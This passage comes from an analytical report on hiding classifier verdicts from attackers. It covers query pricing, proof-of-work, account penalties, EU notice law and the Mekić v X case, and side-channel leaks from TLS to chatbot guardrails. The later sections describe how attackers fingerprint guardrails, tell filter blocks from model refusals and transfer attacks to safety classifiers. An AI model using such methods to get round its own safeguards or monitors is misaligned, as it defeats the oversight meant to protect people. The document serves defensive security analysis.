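### Charging for every query

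A provider can also raise $c_0$, the cost of every query, most simply with a rate limit. This slows the attackers who work hardest to avoid flags the most. If the mail provider lets each account send 100 messages a day, an attacker with ten accounts needs up to 66 days to recover the linear filter by line search, while an attacker with 46 accounts can recover it by binary search in one day. At ten messages a day, the line search takes almost two years and the binary search two days. A tight limit therefore pushes attackers back towards searches that use up more accounts, but ten messages a day would also make the service useless to many honest people.

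Google's Password Checkup, a lookup service that warns people about stolen passwords, deliberately makes each query take more computing time. *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the service checks whether a username and password appear together among more than four billion pairs from data breaches. It has to answer truthfully because people need to know when to change a password. But someone could also use it to test guesses in bulk and find out which stolen passwords belong to whom. Some lookup services answered questions about usernames without requiring this extra computation, which let extortionists easily find out which breaches a victim appeared in.

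The designers wanted anyone to be able to use the service, including people and companies that do not trust Google, so they could not require users to sign in and then limit each account. Instead, before sending each request, the user's device has to run the username and password through a deliberately slow calculation, designed to take more than a second. The designers called this requirement an "inefficient oracle". Guessing through the service should be no easier than guessing on the website where the account is, and an attacker should find it more practical to look for a copy of the stolen data. The designers also required that answering a request should not take the server much more work than making it takes the device, since otherwise an attacker could overload the server with junk requests.

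Honest users barely notice a delay of this size. In the four weeks after the browser extension's release in February 2019, nearly 670,000 people used it for 21 million logins. At one second per login, that is about half a minute of computing per person. Testing four billion guesses at the same rate would take one processor 127 years, or a thousand processors a month and a half. Google was building the feature into Chrome by March 2020, according to *Protecting Accounts from Credential Stuffing* (Wright and Mooney, 2020).

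Slowing each query in this way protects the password database because mapping it takes an enormous number of queries. It would do little to protect the linear mail filter. At one second each, the 640 queries of a binary search take less than 11 minutes, and even the longest line search takes about 18 hours. The provider has to slow some queries much more than others to deter an attacker who needs only a few hundred answers.

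### Puzzles that get harder

In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) require more computation from a user the less their queries look like those of ordinary customers. They use proof of work, a puzzle that a computer has to solve before it gets a service. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed the idea in the early 1990s as a defence against junk mail. In the version that Dziedzic and colleagues use, the server sends a string of characters, and the user's computer has to find an ending that makes a hash of the whole begin with $k$ zeros in binary. The only practical method is trial and error, which takes $2^k$ attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The server can check a solution by computing one hash.

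To set the puzzle's difficulty, the provider trains between 50 and 250 extra models on its own data and has them vote on each query. The more the models disagree, the more the answer reveals about the training data, and the more the query adds to the user's running total. The server compares this total with what an honest user would have built up after the same number of queries, and makes the puzzle's solving time grow exponentially with the difference. With the researchers' settings, the time doubles for about every 93 units of difference.

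In a test of the puzzles against attackers trying to copy a classifier of handwritten digits, an honest user who sent 10,000 digits waited 84 seconds in total instead of 74. An attacker who sent 10,000 unrelated photographs waited 5.9 hours. But the puzzles penalise unusual inputs, so the most successful attacker, who sent 8,000 real pictures of digits, waited only 67 seconds instead of 59 and made a copy that was 99.5% accurate.

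The puzzles also cost an attacker little money, since six hours on one rented processor core costs well under a dollar. The attacker mainly loses time, but an honest customer with an old phone takes longer to solve the same puzzle than one with a fast computer.

Dziedzic and colleagues did not test attackers who search for a single message that gets through. A phisher's drafts presumably look much like the phishing that the mail provider's server sees every day, so the extra models would agree on most of them and the puzzles would stay easy. Messages close to the decision boundary would probably trigger harder puzzles, but a line search sends most of its queries well away from the boundary, and honest borderline messages would trigger harder puzzles too.

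Because the server keeps a separate total for each user, an attacker can start again by opening a new account. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the computation required for each query separately, without a running total, so that spreading queries over several accounts does not reduce the total computation. They left that version for future work.

### Buying, stealing and renting accounts

Attackers can get around penalties on accounts by getting more accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues accept this and treat the price of a new account as the attacker's main expense. A provider can raise that price by asking for a phone number, payment card or identity document at sign-up. If an attacker needs ten accounts to recover the linear filter, raising the price of an account from $1 to $20 raises the total cost from $10 to $200. That would deter a prankster but probably not a professional phisher.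 For an attack that needs 47,000 accounts, the same increase raises the total from $47,000 to $940,000. Penalties therefore protect a complicated classifier, which takes many queries to defeat, far better than a simple one.

Checks at sign-up don't stop an attacker who takes over an existing account. Thomas and colleagues cite earlier research showing that 6.9% of stolen username and password pairs still worked, in some cases years after the theft, because people had reused their passwords. At that rate, a million stolen pairs would open 69,000 accounts. Providers that also check each login's location and device will keep out many of these thieves. If a thief gets in and uses the account for probing, the provider ends up banning the real owner.

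Attackers can also rent access. Three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, with attackers using "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). An API lets a program send queries to a model. A reseller passes on its customers' queries through accounts it controls, so the customers never have to open an account or show an identity document. If the AI company bans an account, the reseller loses it and has to recover the cost from its customers.

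The officials' statement is evidence that attackers can rent access to models, but it mentions no prices, so it doesn't show what a flagged query costs through a reseller. A reseller that keeps losing accounts has good reason to turn away risky queries or charge more for them, and the higher prices would pass the penalties on to the attacker. But if the reseller gets its accounts for almost nothing, for example by stealing them, $c_{\text{flagged}}$ could be close to zero.

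Some attackers have no account to lose. Johnson quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, who describes hackers using older open models with weak safeguards. If the model refuses, they "just start a new session and try, try again". These hackers illustrate how people behave when a refusal has no consequences, although they are not probing a private server check.

### Honest users who send a lot

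Penalties for flagged queries also fall on honest people whose messages the classifier flags by mistake, and most often on those who send the most. Suppose the mail provider wrongly flags one honest message in 1,000 and closes an account at its seventh flag. Someone who sends 200 messages a year can expect to keep the account for 35 years, while a shop that sends 10,000 a year can expect to lose its account in about eight months.

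The provider could look at the proportion of flagged messages instead of the number, and close an account only if more than 1% of its messages are flagged. This would protect the shop, which has only 0.1% of its messages flagged. It would also protect an attacker who uses line searches, which average one flag in about 500 messages. An attacker using a two-stage search, with 2 flags in 63 messages, could add about 140 harmless messages to stay under the limit. Under this rule, an attacker needs at most 99 harmless messages to offset each flagged query.

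Strict penalties also make forgery more damaging. The saboteur does more harm if the provider closes the rival shop's account than if it blocks one newsletter. The provider penalizes the saboteur for any queries flagged while developing the forged paragraph, but once the forgery works, it penalizes the shop instead.

Meta has had to trade strictness against fairness. Gizmodo's *Meta Is Making It Harder to Wind Up in Facebook Jail* reports that civil society groups and the Oversight Board had spent years criticising the company's penalties, which the board considered "disproportionate and opaque". Meta's *How We’re Improving Facebook’s Penalty System* (2023) presents its changes partly as a response to calls for more proportionate penalties, and quotes an outside expert who welcomed the move towards "higher strike-to-penalty thresholds". Higher thresholds spare honest people who break a rule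 by accident, but they let an attacker collect more flagged answers from each account.

In June 2026, the Oversight Board had "due process concerns" about Meta's account bans (Bell, 2026, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*). A month later, Constantin reported that Meta's AI was deleting accounts by mistake and that the owners could often appeal only to more AI (2026, *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*). Germany's regulator for online platforms received more than 2,000 complaints through its portal in 2025. Notebookcheck reports that the most common complaint was that platforms had restricted accounts, content or services without properly explaining why.

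## The case for telling users what was decided and why

If a provider wrongly blocks people's messages or accounts without telling them, they can't contest the decision. Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025) make this argument in terms of basic rights in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, an expert opinion for a Dutch court. Europeans have a right to an effective remedy, but they can't use it unless they can find out what a company has done with their data. If a platform tells users only that their account broke some rule at some point, they have nothing specific to dispute. Secrecy also hurts the provider, because nobody points out its mistakes.

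### A thousand mistakes a day

Suppose a service checks a million items a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is bad. Its classifier catches 99% of the bad items and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

The classifier labels 99.9% of items correctly, yet about ten in eleven of its flags are wrong because harmless items are so much more common than bad ones. If 1 in 100 items were bad, the same classifier would produce 9,900 correct flags and 990 false ones.

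A local check can improve these numbers by removing most harmless items first. If it forwards all 100 bad items and only 9,900 harmless ones, a server check with the same error rates makes about ten false flags a day. The real number would probably be higher, since a harmless message that the first model flags by mistake is more likely than most to be flagged by the second.

If the provider in the table drops flagged items silently, its records show 1,099 successes a day, with no sign of which 1,000 are mistakes. If it trains its next classifier on those records, the new classifier will learn to repeat the mistakes. But if it notifies the senders and one in 20 of those wrongly blocked appeals, it learns of 50 errors a day. That may be enough for it to notice that it keeps blocking one bank's letters.

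Telling users about verdicts also helps victims of forgery. Secrecy makes a forgery harder to develop, but once the saboteur's paragraph is in the rival shop's newsletter, secrecy also keeps the shop from finding out why its customers have stopped replying. If the shop is notified, it can ask for a person to review the newsletter.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, many providers have no choice about giving notice. Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to hosting services, which store material for their users. It covers restrictions that a service imposes because it considers something illegal or against its terms. These include removing an item or making it less visible, stopping payments, and suspending the service or an account. The provider must send the affected user a statement of reasons that contains:

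- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long
- the facts behind the decision, including whether it followed someone's report
- whether software detected the item or made the decision
- the law or contract term concerned, and why the item breaches it
- how the user can challenge the decision

According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the duty applies "at the latest from the date that the restriction is imposed" if the provider has the user's electronic contact details. It does not apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content", or when a provider acts on an order from a court or public authority.

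The exception for commercial content could cover most of what a large platform does. Irion and colleagues added up the actions that X, formerly Twitter, reported for the Netherlands between October 2024 and March 2025. X took 1,506 actions under the law and 4,532,028 under its own rules, and 97% of the actions under its own rules concerned spam and platform manipulation. If the exception covered all of those, X would have to provide statements for about 118,000 actions, or 650 a day. X's category is probably broader than the exception, since a network of fake political accounts is not commercial.

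The exception fits a phisher's main campaign better than the tests before it. If the phisher sends one test draft from each of 640 accounts, the provider sees nothing high-volume until it connects the accounts. The exception also depends on what the content really is, so a provider that mistakes a shop's newsletter for a mass scam still owes the shop a statement. But it won't send one, because it believes the exception applies.

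Two further articles give users ways to appeal. Under Article 20, a platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and it cannot leave the outcome to software alone. Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to a certified independent body, although its decision does not bind the platform. They can also go to court. Both articles apply only to online platforms, which spread users' material to the public, so the invented mail provider would not owe its users these appeals. Small companies are also mostly exempt.

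### Mekić v X

A shadow ban hides someone's posts or account, or makes them harder to find, while that person can still see everyone else's posts (Leiden University, 2025). In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a PhD candidate at the university, posted on X about criticism of a European plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. The post contained the Dutch word for child pornography, and X's automated system restricted his whole account. His name no longer came up as a suggestion, and his posts disappeared from search results and from the timelines of people who did not follow him.

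X did not tell him about the restriction. He found out from other users and wrote to the company, which sent an automatic reply saying that a specialist "may get back to you in select cases". He sued. In January 2024, X's representative told him which post had caused the restriction and that the post had not broken any rule.

In July 2024, the Court of Amsterdam (2024) found that X had breached Article 17 of the Digital Services Act. X argued that it had restricted an account, not a "specific" item, but the judge held that hiding the account also hid its posts. X also argued that its platform had too many posts for it to be expected to send statements of reasons. The judge replied that the Act requires more of large platforms and that X had not backed up its claim.

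Mekić won very little under Article 17. The judge refused to declare that X had acted unlawfully or to order a statement of reasons, because Mekić by then knew why X had restricted him. X had to provide a proper contact point, which a different article requires, and pay him $1.87, the price of about six days of his subscription. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, called the payment the first award of damages under the Act that he knew of, though the judge based it on breach of contract. A platform that gives its reasons only when a user sues therefore risks little in a case like this one.

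Mekić won more under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to see the data companies hold about them. One day before the Article 17 ruling, the same court had ordered X to explain the automated decision. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, X also had to disclose its "reputation scores", its labels and the notes in Guano, a system that records moderation actions on an account. The penalty for not complying was €4,000 a day. X released the notes with large parts blacked out, and appealed.

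The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2026 after reading the full notes and considering X's objections section by section, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). X said that disclosure would help people get round its systems, but the court wanted evidence of a concrete risk and mostly found none. It let X withhold employees' names. It also let X withhold the exact times of automated actions, because it accepted that bots could exploit knowledge of how fast X's systems respond and thought it enough for Mekić to know the day.

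The Dutch state secretary for justice told parliament that the ruling applied existing law without reinterpreting it, and that grounds for refusal succeed only in exceptional circumstances (van Bruggen (2026), *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*). The Digital Services Act is less settled, and as of October 2026 the case law had not clarified whether individuals can enforce it in court (Peers (2026), *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. It has fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules, and the company's owner is challenging the fine with US support (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*). The fine concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, so it does not settle how detailed a statement of reasons must be.

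### What a reason gives away

Techdirt, a technology blog, objects that Article 17 makes websites explain to trolls why the sites removed or hid their posts. It adds that the Mekić ruling may effectively outlaw shadow bans even against malicious people.

A precise, immediate reason for each blocked item also helps an attacker far more than a bare block does. Take the linear mail filter with 64 features, and suppose that every notice names the feature that added most to the message's total. The server can now give 65 different replies instead of two, so each reply can carry up to

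$$\log_2 65 \approx 6.02 \text{ bits.}$$

The minimum number of queries needed to recover the filter drops from 640 to 107. An attacker might not find a method that efficient, but evading the filter immediately becomes easier. A phisher who learns that a message had too many links can remove some without testing the other 63 features. Some of Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers never found a word that affected the verdict, and a notice naming one would have given them what they were looking for.

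X made a similar argument in the GDPR case, saying that bad actors could compare moderation records with the posts and work out which keywords its system looks for. Irion and colleagues replied that the records contain only the results of moderation, not the logic behind it. That is weak reassurance, because UK AISI defeated two of the strongest chatbot classifiers using only their results.

Their other replies are stronger. Reconstructing a complex system takes repeated analysis on a large scale, and the system may change in the meantime. X can check the identity of anyone who requests data, and can refuse some requests from people who systematically break its rules. X also took a month to answer Mekić's first request. Someone who needs thousands of verdicts has little use for a source that takes a month and may ask for identification. These replies don't help a provider that must send an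 Article 17 statement on the day it imposes each restriction.

Article 17 requires a statement to be as specific as is "reasonably possible" in the circumstances, and specific enough for the user to appeal. A provider could argue that naming the exact word or score would be unreasonable because it would help attackers. The 2024 judgment did not rule out this argument, since X had given no evidence for its claim that the duty was disproportionate. The appeal court's decision on timestamps, although under a different law, suggests that a narrow, well-documented security argument can succeed.

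### Compromises between notice and secrecy

The provider could give only a category, such as "phishing" or "spam". A phisher expects to see "phishing", so the category adds little, but the notice still confirms the block, which gives the attacker a hard label. The attacker sometimes also gets a hint when a change of wording moves a message from one category to another. A category alone may also not satisfy the law. X said it had sent Mekić an email in November 2023 explaining that it automatically analyses posts that may be linked to child sexual exploitation and may restrict their reach. The judge said that even if he had received it, it was "worded far too generally" to comply.

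The provider could also delay the notice, but Article 17 leaves little time for this. It could perhaps hold each day's notices until midnight, since the duty runs from the date of the restriction rather than the exact time. Recovering the linear filter would then take ten days, compared with 70 when answers come a week late. A longer delay would be lawful only if the provider also postponed the restriction, which would leave the bad material in place.

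A provider could also give fuller explanations to established accounts, such as those more than a year old. Detailed answers would then be harder to get, because an attacker would have to buy, steal or age an account. But one such account may be enough, since the attacker can do most of the searching from new accounts, which receive bare notices, and save the old one for the few messages where a reason would help most. Honest newcomers, who are least likely to know the rules, would get the worst explanations. In the EU, the provider would still have to give every affected user the full statement, so only details beyond it could depend on an account's age.

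An appeal to a human reviewer can correct a mistake without revealing how the classifier works. But if the provider blocks messages silently and confirms a block only when someone appeals, an attacker can use appeals as queries. With a limit of three appeals per account per month, an attacker would need 214 accounts to get 640 answers in a month. Platforms covered by the Digital Services Act can also temporarily stop processing complaints from people who keep filing obviously unfounded ones after a warning. At five minutes per appeal, reviewers would need about four hours a day to handle the 50 daily appeals in the base-rate example, and about 83 hours to handle 1,000.

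Appeals help the saboteur more than the phisher. A reviewer who looks at a phisher's draft sees phishing, so appealing only draws attention to the account. The saboteur's test paragraphs are harmless, so the reviewer lifts the block and presumably cancels the penalty. The saboteur then knows the forgery works and still has the account. The provider could watch for accounts that win unusually many appeals, but an honest shop that the classifier keeps misclassifying would look the same, and appeals exist to help such customers.

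Finally, the provider could show its verdicts to outside auditors who must keep them confidential. An attacker would learn nothing unless an auditor leaked them. Peers notes that the Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits and to explain their algorithms to regulators. In the base-rate example, an auditor who examined 200 of the day's 1,099 flagged items would expect to find about 182 mistakes, more than enough to show that most flags are wrong. The provider could then correct those 182 and adjust its classifier, but the other 818 or so people whose items it wrongly blocked would still not know about the mistake.

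## Whether a withheld verdict gets out anyway

Withholding or falsifying a verdict achieves little if the attacker can learn the true one some other way. Sceptics argue that attackers usually can, and that they can do a lot of damage even without the verdict, so hiding it at most delays them. Their best evidence comes from cryptography, where engineers have been trying since 1998 to stop web servers from leaking a single bit of information.

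### The bit that cryptographers could not hide

In the 1990s, a browser opening a secure connection chose a secret number, padded it to a standard length and encrypted it with the server's public RSA key. The padded number $m$ had to begin with two fixed bytes, 0 and 2. If the server decrypted a message and found a different beginning, it sent back an error that revealed the mismatch.

Daniel Bleichenbacher showed in 1998 that an attacker could use these errors to decrypt the secret. The attacker records someone's encrypted secret, $c = m^e \bmod N$, where $N$ and $e$ make up the public key. Multiplying $c$ by $s^e$ gives a new message that decrypts to $ms \bmod N$, so the attacker can send the server altered versions of the secret without knowing it. Whenever the server accepts the padding, the attacker learns that

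$$2B \leq ms \bmod N < 3B, \qquad B = 2^{8(\ell - 2)},$$

where $\ell$ is the length of $N$ in bytes. Each acceptance rules out many possible values of $m$, until only one remains. Bleichenbacher estimated that this would take about a million queries. According to Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018), in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, an improved version takes about 10,000 queries on average against the most revealing servers and 18 million against the least revealing.

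The designers of TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, responded by making the errors uniform. From 1999, a server that found bad padding was supposed to replace the secret with a random number and continue. The attacker doesn't know the secret in either case, so the connection fails at a later step with the same error whether the padding was good or bad. The mail provider has the same aim in trying to make "block" and "allow" look alike.

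But the fix created new leaks. A server that generated the random number only after finding bad padding took slightly longer in those cases. Some servers also responded differently if the secret contained the wrong version number. Each new version of TLS had longer and more complicated instructions for avoiding such differences.

Even servers that followed the instructions could leak the verdict through timing. In 2013, AlFardan and Paterson published Lucky Thirteen, an attack on a different kind of padding in TLS. The error messages were identical, but the server processed some correctly padded messages a few hundred clock cycles faster, a difference of about a ten-millionth of a second. An attacker on the same local network could recover a block of text from about 8.4 million connections, or about 520,000 if the text used a restricted set of characters. In 2011, Paterson and two others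 had proved this part of TLS secure on the assumption that an attacker could not tell why a decryption had failed, but Lucky Thirteen showed that real servers did not meet that assumption.

In 2017, Böck and colleagues tried Bleichenbacher's original attack, with minor changes, on current web servers. It worked on almost a third of the 100 most popular domains, including Facebook and PayPal, and they used it to sign a message with Facebook's private key. They could tell the servers' responses apart without measuring small differences in time. Some servers reset the connection after one kind of message and let it time out after another, or sent the same error twice. Others responded differently only if the client stopped partway through the opening exchange. The flaw later came back as a timing leak, according to iTnews' *"Marvin" breathes new life into Bleichenbacher's timing oracle attack*.

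This history should worry a mail provider. The TLS engineers knew exactly which bit they had to hide and had public instructions for hiding it, and many of them still failed. Böck and colleagues concluded that websites should stop using the old key exchange, which was feasible because only about 1% of connections to Cloudflare still used it. A mail provider can't stop reaching verdicts, but it can change its classifier, which makes what attackers have learned about it out of date. A web server has no similar way to undo the theft of a secret from a recorded TLS connection.

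### Four kinds of leak

Suppose the mail provider now drops bad messages silently and tells neither the sender nor the recipient. An attacker could still learn the verdicts in several ways:

| Leak | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different messages | The server returns one error code for a blocked message and another for a full mailbox | Send the same reply in every case |
| Different response times | A blocked message gets a faster reply because the server skips the remaining steps | Run every step, or send all replies after a fixed time |
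| Visible effects | The message never reaches the attacker's second account | Delay the effect, or make it depend on many messages |
| A customer's view | The attacker signs up as a business customer and reads the filter's scores | Withhold the scores from customers, or vet the customers |

Chatbots have the first kind of leak. A chatbot service can refuse a request because a separate guardrail blocked it or because the chatbot itself declined. Hackett and Garraghan (2026), in *Behind the Refusal*, developed a way to tell which happened from outside the service. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, report that this method reached an average F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines the share of guardrail blocks that the method finds with the share of its findings that are right, and 1 is perfect.) The method uses status codes, wording and response times. In a summary of the research,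 the security company Mindgard rates the first two as the most reliable. Response times produced false alarms, because an unprotected chatbot sometimes gives malicious prompts a short answer too.

Sometimes an attacker can easily tell a filter's block from a refusal written by the chatbot, because the blocked reply is empty. When Zhang and colleagues sent disguised harmful requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Anthropic's programming interface, a content filter returned an empty reply to between 82% and 93% of one type of request.

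### How much a time difference gives away

Response times can reveal the structure of a hidden system. In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) timed the replies of OpenAI's image generators DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 and found a series of safety filters that OpenAI had not documented.

To learn the verdict on one particular message, an attacker may have to send it many times. Suppose replies to blocked messages arrive $\delta$ sooner on average, and ordinary variation in response times has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. An attacker who knows the two averages sends $n$ copies and checks which average the replies are closer to. If the variation follows a normal distribution, being right 99% of the time takes about

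$$n \approx 21.6\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \text{ copies.}$$

If a server returns blocked messages 30 milliseconds sooner than others, an attacker can use response times to tell whether a message was blocked. The attacker needs to send 22 copies of the message when response times vary by 30 milliseconds, about 2,200 when they vary by 300 milliseconds, and about 96,000 when they vary by two seconds.

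*Isonomy* (2026) reports measurements in which noise of this kind hid a different secret: whether a language-model server had recently processed the same text and could reuse its work. Reusing 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) typically saved 20 to 40 milliseconds, but requests also waited in a queue for seconds. When the researchers pooled measurements from different levels of traffic, their test could not detect the reuse, even on a server with no protection. An attacker could presumably do better by probing only when the server was quiet.

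AlFardan and Paterson dismiss random delays as a defence because an attacker can average them out by taking more samples. This objection is strong when samples are easy to collect, but an attacker probing the mail filter may lose accounts for sending flagged messages. Doubling the variation in response times quadruples the number of copies of each message the attacker must send. With a 30-millisecond gap between the response times for the two verdicts and 300 milliseconds of variation, recovering the whole linear filter with 99% confidence would take about 4.4 million messages instead of 640, and about half would be flagged.

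A provider can do better by removing the difference in timing. *Mirage* (2026), which also deals with reused text, describes a server that takes the fast path internally but delays the reply until it looks like a slow one. The mail provider could similarly send every reply exactly two seconds after the message arrived, provided that its checks always finished in time. It would still need to measure the reply times, even if its programmers followed the rules for writing code whose running time does not depend on a secret. *SILENT* (2025) cites attacks such as Hertzbleed and Spectre as evidence that such code can still leak, because hardware does not always behave as programmers expect.

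### Effects that the provider cannot hide

Attackers often have easier ways to learn a verdict than timing. Penalties meant to deter probing can also reveal it, since an attacker can send copies of one test message from a new account and see whether the provider closes the account. If the provider closes accounts at the seventh flag, recovering the linear filter this way takes 4,480 messages and uses up about 320 accounts.

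A phisher can also infer the verdict from whether victims respond. If one delivered message in 1,000 brings in a stolen password, and the phisher sends 4,700 copies of a draft that all get through the filter, there is less than a 1% chance that nobody responds. No response therefore suggests that either the filter is dropping the draft or the draft is unconvincing. The provider cannot prevent this inference without stopping the phishing itself. But the method is slow, since each answer takes thousands of messages instead of one.

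An attacker can tell at once when an attack on a chatbot has succeeded, because the reply contains what they asked for. A provider can disguise the reason for a refusal or send a decoy, but it cannot hide a real answer from the person who receives it. Apple's photo-matching plan was unusual in that neither verdict on a single picture produced anything the attacker could see.

### Proofpoint's scores

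The fourth kind of leak occurred in a real mail filter, made by the security company Proofpoint. The filter added a header containing spam scores to each message, mostly so that customers could see how it had rated their mail. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published code that uses a collection of these scores to train a copy of the scoring model. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists the problem in *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*. According to a record by AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the researchers used what they learned from the copy to write malicious emails that got past the live system.

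An outsider could see the scores without becoming a customer. If someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, a customer's mail server could return the message with Proofpoint's header still attached.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The company says the copied score was an intermediate result that did not directly determine what was blocked, and that most customers also used a second, newer filter. It recommended that customers reject mail to nonexistent addresses before that mail reached their own servers. They could also remove the header, which Proofpoint says does not affect how well the product works.

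The case supports the sceptics on one point, that information meant for customers can reach attackers by an unplanned route. It is weaker evidence on whether a provider can keep a bare verdict secret, because Proofpoint was disclosing scores and could stop with almost no downside.

### Making refusals look alike

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, studied what attackers gain from knowing which part of a system blocked them. They protected a chatbot with one classifier for requests and another for replies, and tested it with requests for help in causing severe harm. The most effective standard attack they had tried never succeeded against this system. An attack developed on the system itself, by someone who could see which part had blocked each attempt, succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 33% for an attack prepared on a substitute system.

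The second attack succeeded less than half as often as the first, but this doesn't show how much hiding the blocking stage helps, because the attacks differed in other ways too. The first used 507 hours of computing on high-end chips and the second only 15. The first was developed on the real target using only yes-or-no answers, while the second was developed on a substitute whose exact scores the researchers could read. They also chose the most promising versions of the second attack by trying them on individual parts of the target, which an outsider could not do if the stages were hidden. A real outsider might therefore do worse than 33%, or do better by using more computing time.

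McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look similar, whichever part of the system produces them. When a classifier blocks a request, for example, the service could have the chatbot write the refusal. At the time of the study, Anthropic's programming interface for Claude Opus 4 showed which part had blocked a request, and outsiders could infer it for OpenAI's GPT-5.

They also recommend running every stage even after an early one has blocked the request, so that attackers cannot infer from the response time where the block happened. The extra computation can be small. The service in the earlier example, which flags about 2,000 of its million daily requests, would do extra work on 0.2% of them, though an attacker could raise that share by sending more bad requests.

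Tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest how often uniform refusals could mislead an attacker. When they ran one guardrail with two chatbots, the guardrail blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 disguised harmful requests, and the chatbots refused another 34 to 44. An attacker who assumed that every refusal came from the guardrail would be wrong about more than half of them. UK AISI's search depended on knowing whether the classifier had flagged each input, so such errors would presumably have slowed it.

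Uniform refusals hide only the source of a block. If the chatbot would answer a request on its own, any refusal must come from a guardrail, however the service words it.

### Recognising a guardrail by its mistakes

Yang, Wu and colleagues use this fact in *Peering Behind the Shield* (2025) to find out which guardrail a service has installed. Many services use guardrails that anyone can download, such as Meta's LlamaGuard. The researchers construct harmless prompts that one of these guardrails flags but other safety systems should pass. If a service refuses those prompts, it probably uses that guardrail.

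Suppose the downloaded guardrail refuses a share $r_t$ of the test prompts and the service refuses a share $r$. The match score is

$$\left(\frac{\min(r, r_t)}{r_t}\right)^2,$$

and a score above 0.5 counts as a match. If the guardrail refuses 90% of the prompts and the service 70%, the score is 0.60 and the method reports a match. If the service refuses only 60%, the score is 0.44 and it does not.

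Yang and colleagues tested a method for detecting four guardrails that might be checking users' requests. For each of two chatbots, they built 11 test services, ten with different guardrails and one with none. The method was right every time. It relies only on whether the service refused, so making refusals look alike would not stop it.

Once attackers identify the guardrail, they can download it and study it on their own machines. The provider's supposedly private server check is then as exposed as a local one. The method can't identify a guardrail that the attacker has no copy of, which is a good reason to build a private one. But many providers adapt a public model, and Yang and colleagues include adapted versions among their targets.

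### Attacks that need no verdicts

An attacker who has a classifier similar enough to the provider's can prepare an attack on it and transfer that attack to the provider's, with little need for the provider's verdicts. McKenzie and colleagues prepared an attack on a substitute and then sent the target only 40 queries for each harmful request, which they note makes monitoring less likely to catch it. Hidden verdicts and penalties do little against an attack that needs so few queries. The provider has to make its classifier different from any the attacker can get. McKenzie and colleagues suggest training it on private data or building it from a model that nobody outside the company has. They also warn against releasing close relatives of the classifier or letting the public query them through a separate moderation service.

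ROBOT shows how a flaw in one server can put another at risk. WhatsApp's main website did not have Bleichenbacher's flaw, but several other WhatsApp servers did, and they used a certificate that was also valid for the main site. Böck and colleagues think an attacker could have impersonated the main site by attacking those servers. Similarly, if the mail provider used one classifier for both its consumer app and a business product that displays scores, hiding the verdicts in the app would be pointless.

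Hidden verdicts still limit what a phisher can do with a transfer attack. If one in four of the surrogate's drafts gets past the server, a phisher who can't tell which ones has to send a mixture, and three quarters of the targets never receive a message. Hiding verdicts does much less against someone who wants a single dangerous answer from a chatbot, because that person can try a few prepared prompts and see which one works.

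### Replacing the classifier before attackers finish

If hiding verdicts only delays the attacker, the provider can use the delay to change the classifier. Suppose mapping the classifier takes $T$ days and the provider replaces it every $R$ days. If $R$ is less than $T$, the attacker never finishes. If $R$ is greater, the attacker has an up-to-date map for a fraction $1 - T/R$ of the time. For example, if the provider replaces the classifier monthly, a map that takes 14 days to make is current for about half of each month.

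Retraining also has to change the classifier enough that an old map is of little use. Suppose the provider of the linear filter with 64 features reports verdicts a week late and retrains every 30 days. An attacker with no map can finish in 14 days with the two-round search described earlier, which draws about 1,984 flags and uses up about 284 accounts at seven flags each. If retraining then moves each crossing of the decision boundary by at most 1.5% of its range, the attacker has to search only a small interval around each old crossing. That takes ten messages and about five flags for each crossing, so updating the map uses up about 46 accounts, one sixth as many as the first search.

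An attacker who wants only a message that passes may not need to update the map at all. Let $\rho$ be the chance that a message which passed the old classifier also passes the new one. If an attacker has $k$ such messages and their chances are independent, at least one still works with probability

$$1 - (1 - \rho)^k.$$

If an attacker has 20 messages and each has a 10% chance of still working against a new classifier, at least one will work 88% of the time. If each has a 1% chance, the figure is 18%. The new classifier therefore has to close nearly all of the old gaps, including ones the provider doesn't know about.

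There is little public evidence on this. Yao and colleagues proposed changing a guardrail's rules over time but did not test it. Proofpoint says that it updates its spam rules every five minutes and that its newer filter adjusts in real time and separately for each recipient. Separate adjustment would help even if it were slow, because an attacker who tests drafts on their own mailbox would be learning a different filter from the victim's. But Proofpoint gives no measurements to support these claims, and five-minute updates would do little if they left the underlying word scores mostly unchanged. AVID records that the researchers got past the live system, but not how long their emails kept working.

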